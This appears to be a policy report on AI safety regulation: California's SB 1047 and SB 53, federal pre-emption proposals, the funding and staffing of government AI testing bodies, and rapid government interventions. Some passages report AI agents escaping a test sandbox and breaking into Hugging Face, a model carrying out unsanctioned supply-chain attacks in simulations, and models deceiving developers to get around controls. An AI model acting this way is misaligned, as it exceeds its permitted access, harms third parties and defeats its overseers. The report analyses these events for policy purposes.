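The duties in SB 1047 were meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

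The duties began before training:

- **Before training**, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check.
- **Before release or commercial use**, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill banned release. The ban also applied to internal deployment, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance.
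- **Afterwards**, it had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, pay for an independent audit every year.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing would have risked a $10 million penalty for a first violation. Courts could also have ordered a developer to stop before a disaster occurred.

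### Seven months in the legislature

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May and the Assembly on 28 August (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Legislators had time to revise the text. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between early June and late August alone.

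California laws signed in September normally take effect on the following 1 January. Most of SB 1047's duties would therefore have applied less than 11 months after its introduction, whereas the EU took 63 months to gain enforcement powers over general-purpose models. California had the easier task of writing a much narrower law for a single state.

The bill failed because the governor vetoed it, and faster drafting would not have changed that. An override needed two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate had passed the bill by that margin, but the Assembly vote had fallen six short. The obstacle was therefore a lack of political will in the governor's office rather than the legislature.

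Industry opposition may explain part of the decision. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) notes staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the influence of rich technology companies. The veto message doesn't show whether lobbying swayed Newsom, since a governor who gave in to it would probably offer the same reasons as one who found the arguments convincing.

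### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The message therefore only partly supports Rinehart's reading of the veto as a decision to keep an option open. Newsom objected to this particular bill on four grounds. The replies to these objections come from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, which also contains statements from the bill's three sponsoring organisations.

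Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Wiener replied that Newsom was accusing the bill of going both too far and not far enough. This criticism is fair, since the danger of small models is a reason to widen the bill, while Newsom's concern for innovation is a reason to narrow it. But Newsom had identified a real weakness. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold every year from 2027, but the statute fixed the minimum cost at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed exempt.

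The bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in risky settings or for important decisions, and Newsom thought it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions. The sponsors did not answer this objection directly. One partial answer is that the bill's main duties fell on whoever trained a covered model, and a shop that used the model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties. Another is that in the EU, rules based on intended purpose suited hiring tools but did not work for general-purpose models.

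Newsom wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Two of the most cited, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, supported it. Their support shows that the bill had informed backers, but it is not itself evidence that catastrophe was likely. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also sponsored the bill, argued more persuasively that the veto was a gamble because the threats might materialise quickly. This corresponds to the case in the earlier worked example where a government that waits for proof will probably act too late.

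Newsom also cited work by the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, on national security risks. The bill already required developers to consider that institute's guidance.

Newsom wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Wiener replied in general terms that regulators had to act decisively because AI was advancing rapidly. The bill was fairly adaptable. Besides the yearly threshold updates, it required developers to review their safety plans annually, and its general duty of reasonable care could cover dangers that legislators had not foreseen.

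Wiener also complained that the governor's office had not offered this input while legislators could still amend the bill. If he was right, the process wasted time, because legislators could have changed a threshold in a few weeks but after the veto had to start again the next year.

### From the expert report to SB 53

Newsom announced a group of experts along with the veto. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* lists Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, among them. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the group asked legislators in its March 2025 draft to consider making companies disclose risks, having an independent third party evaluate models, protecting whistleblowers and assessing the need for a system for reporting harmful models to the government. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier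 AI Policy* (2025), came out that June and drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations.

FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates Wiener's introduction of SB 53 to 7 January 2025, two months before the experts' draft. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The table compares the vetoed bill with the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

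| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training; redacted version published | Required and published |
| Unreasonable risk | Release banned | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut models down | No duty |
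| Outside checks | Annual independent audit from 2026 | Developer describes how it uses third parties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Internal deployment | Tests and safeguards required first | Regular summaries of risk assessments sent to the state |
| Public report on each new model | No equivalent | Required by the time of release |
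| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for the gravest violations | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the computing threshold | Agency issues new rules every year | Department recommends changes to the legislature every year |

SB 53, the California law that followed, kept SB 1047's requirements to write and follow a safety plan, along with its whistleblower protections. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits.

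SB 53 is also hard to reconcile with Newsom's reasons for the veto. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and concentrates on the richest companies, despite his objection that smaller models may be as dangerous. Its requirements depend no more on how customers use a model than SB 1047's did. It is less adaptable than SB 1047 in one respect, because the state's technology department can only recommend a new threshold, and legislators have to pass a law to change it.

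### What the year's wait gained and lost

SB 53's main advantage over SB 1047 was that the governor would sign it. It also gives officials regular information about internal deployment and the public a risk summary for each new frontier model from a large developer. SB 53 further improves on SB 1047 by dropping the $100 million minimum training cost. As computing becomes cheaper, a powerful model could cost less to train than a fixed minimum, but under SB 53 even a smaller company that trains one has to report serious incidents.

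*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature passed its version, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, as SB 1047 did, and is due to apply from January 2027. New York's legislature also acted quickly, and about 18 months of the delay before the law applies fall after its vote.

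The veto delayed the duties common to SB 1047 and SB 53 by a year, from January 2025 to January 2026. The harm from this delay was modest, because the largest developers already published safety plans voluntarily. The loss of SB 1047's other duties was more serious, and SB 53 did not restore them.

Lawmakers did learn something from the delay, since the expert group gathered evidence and SB 53 adopted the group's emphasis on disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reports. But the group's draft had also suggested independent evaluation, which SB 53 did not require. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Newsom signed the second bill only after it "was softened to overcome industry pushback". This suggests that the provisions on outside checks were weakened more to get the bill signed than because of new evidence.

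Ziosi and colleagues view SB 53 more favourably, as a way to ease the dilemma of acting too early or too late. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. On this view, SB 53 resembles the cheap preparation in the earlier worked example, but it works only if the state gets the relevant information.

### SB 53 and the Hugging Face attack

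SB 53's first serious test was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. KQED reports that the law did not oblige OpenAI to tell the state. The law requires reports of incidents that cause death or injury, or of harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The break-in caused no deaths or injuries and no harm from a catastrophic risk.

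The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided this substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. It excludes only evaluations designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower than that. A duty to report was therefore arguable, but the state would have had to show both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe.

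SB 1047's definition fitted the attack better. It covered incidents in which a model acted without a user's request or important technical controls failed, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours of learning of it.

That report would still have come too late to stop the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks. If so, those signs might have started the 72-hour clock sooner and made an earlier warning possible.

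Nobody can say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on risky use exempted "reasonable evaluation", so lawyers would have argued over whether it was reasonable to test hacking agents with their safety filters off in an environment they could escape. An auditor might have found the flaw that let them out, but might also have checked only the paperwork and missed it. OpenAI might have built a safer test environment to avoid liability. A shutdown switch would have helped only once somebody at the company knew what the agents were doing.

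SB 53 is a reason for caution about these possibilities, because it already required OpenAI to have a plan for risks from internal deployment, including models that get around oversight, and the attack happened anyway. It is just as uncertain whether SB 1047 would have stifled innovation, as CalChamber predicted, because no developer ever had to comply with it.

There is also little evidence yet on how well California enforces SB 53. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI in February of breaking the law over its GPT-5.3 Codex model, and that OpenAI denied it. The title page of the state's own suit over the July attack cites general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first official summary of them is not due until January 2027. Until then, a low number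 of known cases could mean that developers are complying, that the law covers few incidents or that the state is not pursuing violations.

### Newsom's second group of experts

Newsom issued an executive order on AI oversight in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in AI alignment and law at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The advisers were to consider, among other options, independent inspectors inside AI companies and an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models.

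The report came out on 18 November, two months after the order. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main recommendations:

- The state, and not the companies, should set minimum safety standards.
- Independent testers should check models during training, development and deployment.
- Developers should report more types of incident and have verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
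- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

The first three largely revive ideas from SB 1047, which provided for annual audits, a shutdown capability, broader incident reports and a state board to approve rules. The proposals go further in other respects. Under the 2024 bill, the attorney general could have sought a court order, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The bill also addressed AI that builds AI. It would have required developers to explain how their tests dealt with a model's use in creating another dangerous model, but it set no cap.

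The change of position has two plausible explanations, and both are probably true. The July attack and dozens of similar incidents gave Newsom the empirical evidence he had demanded in his veto message, which is the purpose of waiting to regulate. The incidents also made oversight more popular and industry objections easier to resist, a pattern that resembles the history of American car safety.

The recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation. If a new bill takes as long as SB 53 did, it will apply from January 2028, three years after SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have begun and two years after its first audits would have. A two-thirds vote in both houses could make the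 new law effective immediately. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, has urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

However, California has already passed part of the framework for outside checks. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The September order directed agencies to speed up work on both. Compulsory audits would be much harder to start without recognised auditors, so these laws should shorten the delay if legislators adopt the rest of the framework.

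### Congress and state laws

Wiener justified a state bill partly by "Congress's continuing paralysis" over technology regulation. Congress has since come closer to limiting what states can do than to passing comprehensive rules of its own. In June 2025, GovTech noted that President Trump's main spending bill contained a moratorium on state regulation of AI. The next month, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order cannot itself repeal those laws.

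Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious attempt to combine federal rules with pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. On 4 June 2026 they published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which is 269 pages long according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The proposed bargain, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

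Obernolte introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks later, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that larger developers would face stricter duties, including independent audits, risk-management plans and incident reports. The bill Newsom vetoed required audits, but SB 53, the law he signed, does not, so the federal proposal is stronger on that point. The FRONTIER Act would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

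Uniform rules would spare developers from meeting several sets of requirements, and a strong federal law would also protect people in states that have no such law. But if the bar on state laws began at once and federal duties took two years to apply, people would have neither state nor federal protection during those two years. A three-year bar like the one in the June draft would probably also block most of California's new recommendations, which concern how companies train and test models. It would remove an advantage of having many governments, which is that one can act when another fails to.

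The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses following the November elections. That may help a bill with strong safety duties pass, but the president can veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each house.

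## Money, staff and skills in government AI testing bodies

Audits and incident reports are of little use to a government that cannot evaluate them. The best-known public bodies that do this work are the UK's AI Security Institute, a small centre in the US Department of Commerce and the EU's AI Office. The UK institute has the most money and testers, and the EU office has the strongest legal powers. The US centre has the smallest budget, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

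### Budgets, staff and powers

The UK institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *About* page lists £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The US centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that over 40 of the EU office's staff work in its safety unit, and that most of them have technical backgrounds. The EU's funding and the UK's total staff in the table come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025).

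| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | £66 million a year (latest figure) | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | €46.5 million (2025 report) |
| Staff | About 250 (August 2025); over 100 technical (latest figure) | No figure available | Over 140, with over 40 in the safety unit (mid-2026) |
| Computing power | Priority access to public facilities worth over £1.5 billion (latest figure) | No figure available | No figure available |
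| Access to models | By agreement, including before release | By agreement | Can demand access since August 2026 |
| Power over release | None | None | Can restrict or recall models since August 2026 |

These figures are less comparable than they look. The £1.5 billion is the value of national computing programmes, not money the institute can spend. Transformer compares the EU's €46.5 million with the UK institute's initial £100 million, so the EU figure may cover more than one year.

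The EU headcount also covers much more than testing. The European Commission lists units for robotics, health, innovation policy and "AI for Societal Good" as well as safety and compliance. The fairest comparison with the UK's 100 technical staff is the safety unit, which is less than half that size. Not all of the UK specialists test models either, as some of their time goes to researching safeguards and awarding grants.

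### The US centre in 2026

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It survived the change of government, but MeriTalk notes that its name and mission statement changed. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

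In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described the appointment as temporary from the outset, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had only an acting director, Arvind Raman, who also runs its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has a budget of more than $1 billion. The centre had no full-time head in the months after the Hugging Face attack, when demand for its work was probably greatest.

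The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

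Closeness to a head of government does not by itself make a testing body less independent. The UK institute (AISI) advertises its backing from the prime minister's office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. But AISI still publishes unwelcome results. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. Outsiders can check such a finding, or at least ask the government what it did about it, which they cannot do with an American report that nobody outside the government has seen.

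### Proposals for a larger budget

Congress provided at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI in fiscal 2026. Up to $10 million of this could go to the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. NIST's budget office puts the centre's current funding at $11 million.

The administration requested $28 million for the centre for fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would expand the centre but cut NIST's laboratory programmes by $115 million, to $729 million. Members of the House urged colleagues to fund NIST's AI work in full (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). OpenAI has also called for more money for the centre. A developer that expects the government to test its models benefits from quick, competent testers.

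Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by mid-November. The House committee sent its spending bill, *H.R. 8845* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026), to the full House on 15 May. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft only on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. Congress usually covers such gaps with temporary funding at the previous year's level, which makes it hard for an agency to hire for an expansion it may not get.

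A separate bill from Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits spending, but Congress must still provide the money each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

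The centre's small budget reflects Congress's priorities more than the limits of what the American state can pay for. The Senate draft contains $81.1 billion in discretionary spending, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, and $100 million would be about 0.12% of that. Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, supported an increase but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

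### Why hiring takes so long

Governments cannot quickly turn money into expertise, as the EU's experience shows. In May 2024 the EU planned an AI Office of 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. Sixty were to come from the Commission's existing staff, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* says the office hoped to recruit the other 80. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to at least 160. In mid-2026 Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, still gave the total only as "more than 140".

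Pay is one reason. Transformer found that recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with very low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, observed that the salaries would be good in almost any other field. The Commission's rigid pay scales allow no exception for AI, whereas the UK institute can pay more than ordinary civil service rates.

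Hiring at the EU's AI Office takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said that some applicants took other jobs while they waited. The office can employ only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance its staff across the 27 member states' nationalities. The UK institute considers people of nearly all nationalities for many of its technical jobs. At both bodies, work with classified information about weapons requires security clearance, which takes more time and further reduces the number of eligible candidates.

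These obstacles affected senior posts too. More than a year after its launch, the AI Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. The office had still attracted strong specialists, including one from Google and one from the UK institute. At least two people moved in the other direction in 2025, so some of this recruitment only moves a small pool of experts between governments.

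Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that the AI Office's safety and compliance units should have at least 200 staff between them. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the safety unit's 40 people are the starting point, the office would need to add 120 in about four years, or 30 a year. It added roughly 40 a year between 2024 and 2026, so the 2030 target is achievable if most new recruits go into supervision. The Commission has announced 38 more posts, about a third of the 120 required. The gap may be smaller, because some of the compliance unit's staff also supervise these models.

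Hiring speed matters less if a government starts early. The EU announced its staffing plan 26 months before its powers over general-purpose models took effect, and needed most of that time to carry out the plan.

### The cost of a thorough test

Testing an AI agent requires computing power as well as staff, and the amount of computing power affects the result. An agent reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers normally stop it after a fixed number of tokens. In July 2026 the UK institute, AISI, published *More compute, more capability*, a study of what happens when testers raise that limit.

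The researchers gave recent models a set of narrow hacking tasks and varied the limit on tokens. They estimated each model's time horizon, the measure METR uses, at an 80% success rate. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. No model solved about 8% of the tasks until the limit reached at least 10 million. The institute's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

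Low token limits distort test results because they cut off the longest tasks first. The researchers found that the number of tokens a task requires rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. An agent that fails a long task under a low limit may have lacked the ability or just run out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that if scores are still rising when a test stops, the test has measured only part of what the model can do.

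With the low limit, the institute had estimated that time horizons for hacking doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress. A government that can afford only the low-limit test would therefore measure roughly the same ability in today's best model as a well-funded tester would have measured in the best model of a year earlier. Low-limit tests also understate the rate of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit.

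Testing a model on 80 hacking tasks, ten times each, at $10 per million tokens would cost a government $20,000 if every run used its full limit of 2.5 million tokens, and $400,000 if the limit were 50 million. Testing 20 new models a year at the higher limit would cost $8 million, or 80% of the US centre's budget, before staff salaries or tests for biological risks. At a tenth of the token price, the bill would be $800,000, and salaries would be the main constraint. The estimate depends on what companies charge, and developers may give government testers free access. It is also on the high side, since many runs end early.

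Attackers also have to pay for tokens, so a danger that appears only in very costly tests may be less urgent. But at the price in the example, 50 million tokens cost $500, which many criminals could afford. The price per token is also falling, so capabilities that are expensive to use today may soon be cheap.

The link between tokens and task length comes from hacking and software tasks, in which an agent can run its code and correct its mistakes, and it may not hold for other kinds of task. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. Testers can also waste money by setting limits too high. The institute is developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, and has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. If these methods work, testers will be able to do more with a small budget, but the institute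 still lists this as an open question. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the study as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Security adds to the expense. The UK institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its own cyber tests. In October it described how it had improved the security of its testing environment and what work remained. A public body that tests hacking agents runs some of the same risks as OpenAI did in July and needs engineers to contain them.

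### Drug regulators and developers' spending

Drug regulators are a misleading comparison for AI testing bodies in at least two ways, though people who think governments underspend on AI testing often use it. The FDA's budget is several billion dollars a year, hundreds of times that of the US centre. But the FDA also oversees food, medical devices and tobacco and inspects factories around the world, whereas only a few companies make frontier models. On the other hand, the FDA's budget leaves out most of the cost of the evidence it uses, because drug companies pay for the clinical trials. A government that runs its own tests on AI models has to pay for more of the evidence itself.

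A closer comparison is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls and is in the same department as the US centre. The Senate's draft would give it $414.2 million, more than 40 times the centre's current budget. The two bodies still do different work, since the bureau handles licences and investigations for many technologies. But the gap shows that Congress will fund technical oversight when it sees a national security issue and has given an agency a law to enforce.

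The gap with developers is even larger. Companies invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024, according to Stanford researchers cited in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. That is 25,000 times the US centre's budget. But the $250 billion covers all kinds of AI, and testers do not have to build data centres or train models. Auditing a company's accounts also costs far less than running the company.

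Industry spending matters mainly because it raises the price of the researchers and computing power that government testing bodies also need. A budget that stays constant while industry spending grows therefore buys less each year. A more useful measure of a budget is how many models it could pay to test thoroughly before release. In the example above, $10 million would barely cover one type of risk, while $100 million would cover several and leave money for staff.

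### Skills elsewhere in government

Most officials who deal with AI work outside testing bodies. Many buy AI for their own departments, which takes some of the same skills as regulating it. The GAO examined 13 such purchases at four agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, and 44 related contracts and agreements. It chose them for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common each problem is across the government.

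Officials at all of the agencies GAO interviewed said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. One team at Veterans Affairs struggled to choose criteria for comparing bids because it lacked technical knowledge. Officials at a cybersecurity agency said the shortage delayed their purchases.

Contracting was also slow. Senior leaders at Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary contract could take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. OpenAI would release about ten better models in that time, at the average interval in METR's log. Emergency-management officials avoided the wait by using an existing contract, but its terms did not let them require tests after the purchase.

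The agencies were not learning systematically from these experiences either. Veterans Affairs abandoned a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 because the improvement it offered did not justify the cost. Officials recorded no lessons, although the department was buying several other AI tools for the same purpose. GAO recommended that the four agencies require staff to collect lessons, and all of them agreed. Collecting lessons costs little and does not require hiring anyone from an AI company.

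Officials on the military's Maven project found their early contracts too vague to hold suppliers to account, so they wrote stricter terms into later ones. They also gave several companies small contracts to test their products before making a larger commitment. Slow procurement is therefore partly due to habits and rules, which governments can change faster than they can train data scientists.

Capacity also influences which policies officials propose. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on 49 policy documents from 19 states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published its AI plan in July 2026 and four afterwards. North Carolina already required its agencies to list and monitor the AI systems they used, but none of its AI rules gave residents a specific right to challenge a decision made with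 AI or have it corrected. The proposals closest to such a right were only advisory.

Limited staffing was part of the explanation. One council member said the plan matched the pace of some commitments to the available capacity, because they would otherwise have overburdened the people carrying them out. An existing office can take on an inventory, but a complaints process needs new staff and legal authority. The same member distinguished the plan from its budget: "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates."

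If officials elsewhere reason the same way, comparing laws with budgets will understate how much capacity matters, since the most demanding rules never reach a legislature. Nine interviews in one state are not enough to establish this. Council members may also find it easier to blame a staff shortage than a lack of will, and one said the large AI companies had "enormous influence". Two bills that would create stronger duties have been stuck in committee since 2025, a delay that has more to do with legislators than with staffing.

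Gaikwad and colleagues also cite a review that searched public records for evidence that agencies had implemented 45 federal requirements on AI, and found it for fewer than 40% of them. Agencies may have met some of the others without publishing evidence, but Congress and the public could not tell from those records whether they had.

### Whether findings change decisions

More staff and computing power make testers more likely to find a dangerous capability, but the finding protects people only if a company or government acts on it. The UK institute says that its access to developers lets it support their safety decisions. To check this, outsiders would need to know what its testers found, when they told the developer, and what the developer then changed or delayed, information that staffing figures don't include.

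The thalidomide case showed that staff numbers can matter little when a single reviewer's doubts have legal force. The UK institute has over 100 specialists, but whatever they find, it cannot stop a developer from releasing a model.

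## Cases in which governments acted within weeks or months

Governments have sometimes acted on AI much faster than the EU and California passed laws. Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT ten days after a data breach in 2023. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models three days after their release. The table compares five cases.

| Case | Trigger | Legal power | Time to action | Effect | How long it lasted |
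|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT, March 2023 | Data breach and wider privacy concerns | EU privacy law (GDPR) | 10 days after the breach | OpenAI blocked Italian users | 29 days |
| China's interim rules on generative AI, 2023 | Spread of chatbots after ChatGPT | New rules under existing statutes | 126 days from draft to application | Duties for all public services | Still in force in 2025 |
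| US export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Report of a way around a model's safeguards | Export control law | 3 days after release | Anthropic switched off two models worldwide | 18 days |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No single event; followed break-ins by AI agents | None | 70 days after OpenAI disclosed its break-in | Six companies made pledges | First deadline is 31 December |
| California's suit against OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI's July break-in | State law on public nuisance | 118 days after the disclosure | None yet | Undecided |

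### Italy and China in 2023

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the final decision in the case, also lists false statements about people and the lack of any age check among the grounds for the order.

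The GDPR allows authorities to impose such temporary limits, and this one took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority's president had acted alone under a procedure for urgent cases, and its board ratified the order on 8 April. The authority then published the changes OpenAI had to make and gave it until 30 April to comply with the main demands. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI made changes.

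Italy's data protection authority took ten days to issue its temporary order against ChatGPT, but needed another 19 months to decide that OpenAI had broken the law. It fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal. The authority could act quickly because it had the power to restrict the service before finishing its investigation.

China took about four months to draft new rules for generative AI and bring them into force. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023, accepted comments for a month and issued the final text in July with six other agencies. The rules applied from 15 August. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must use lawfully obtained training data and keep out content the state prohibits. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and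 register its algorithms.

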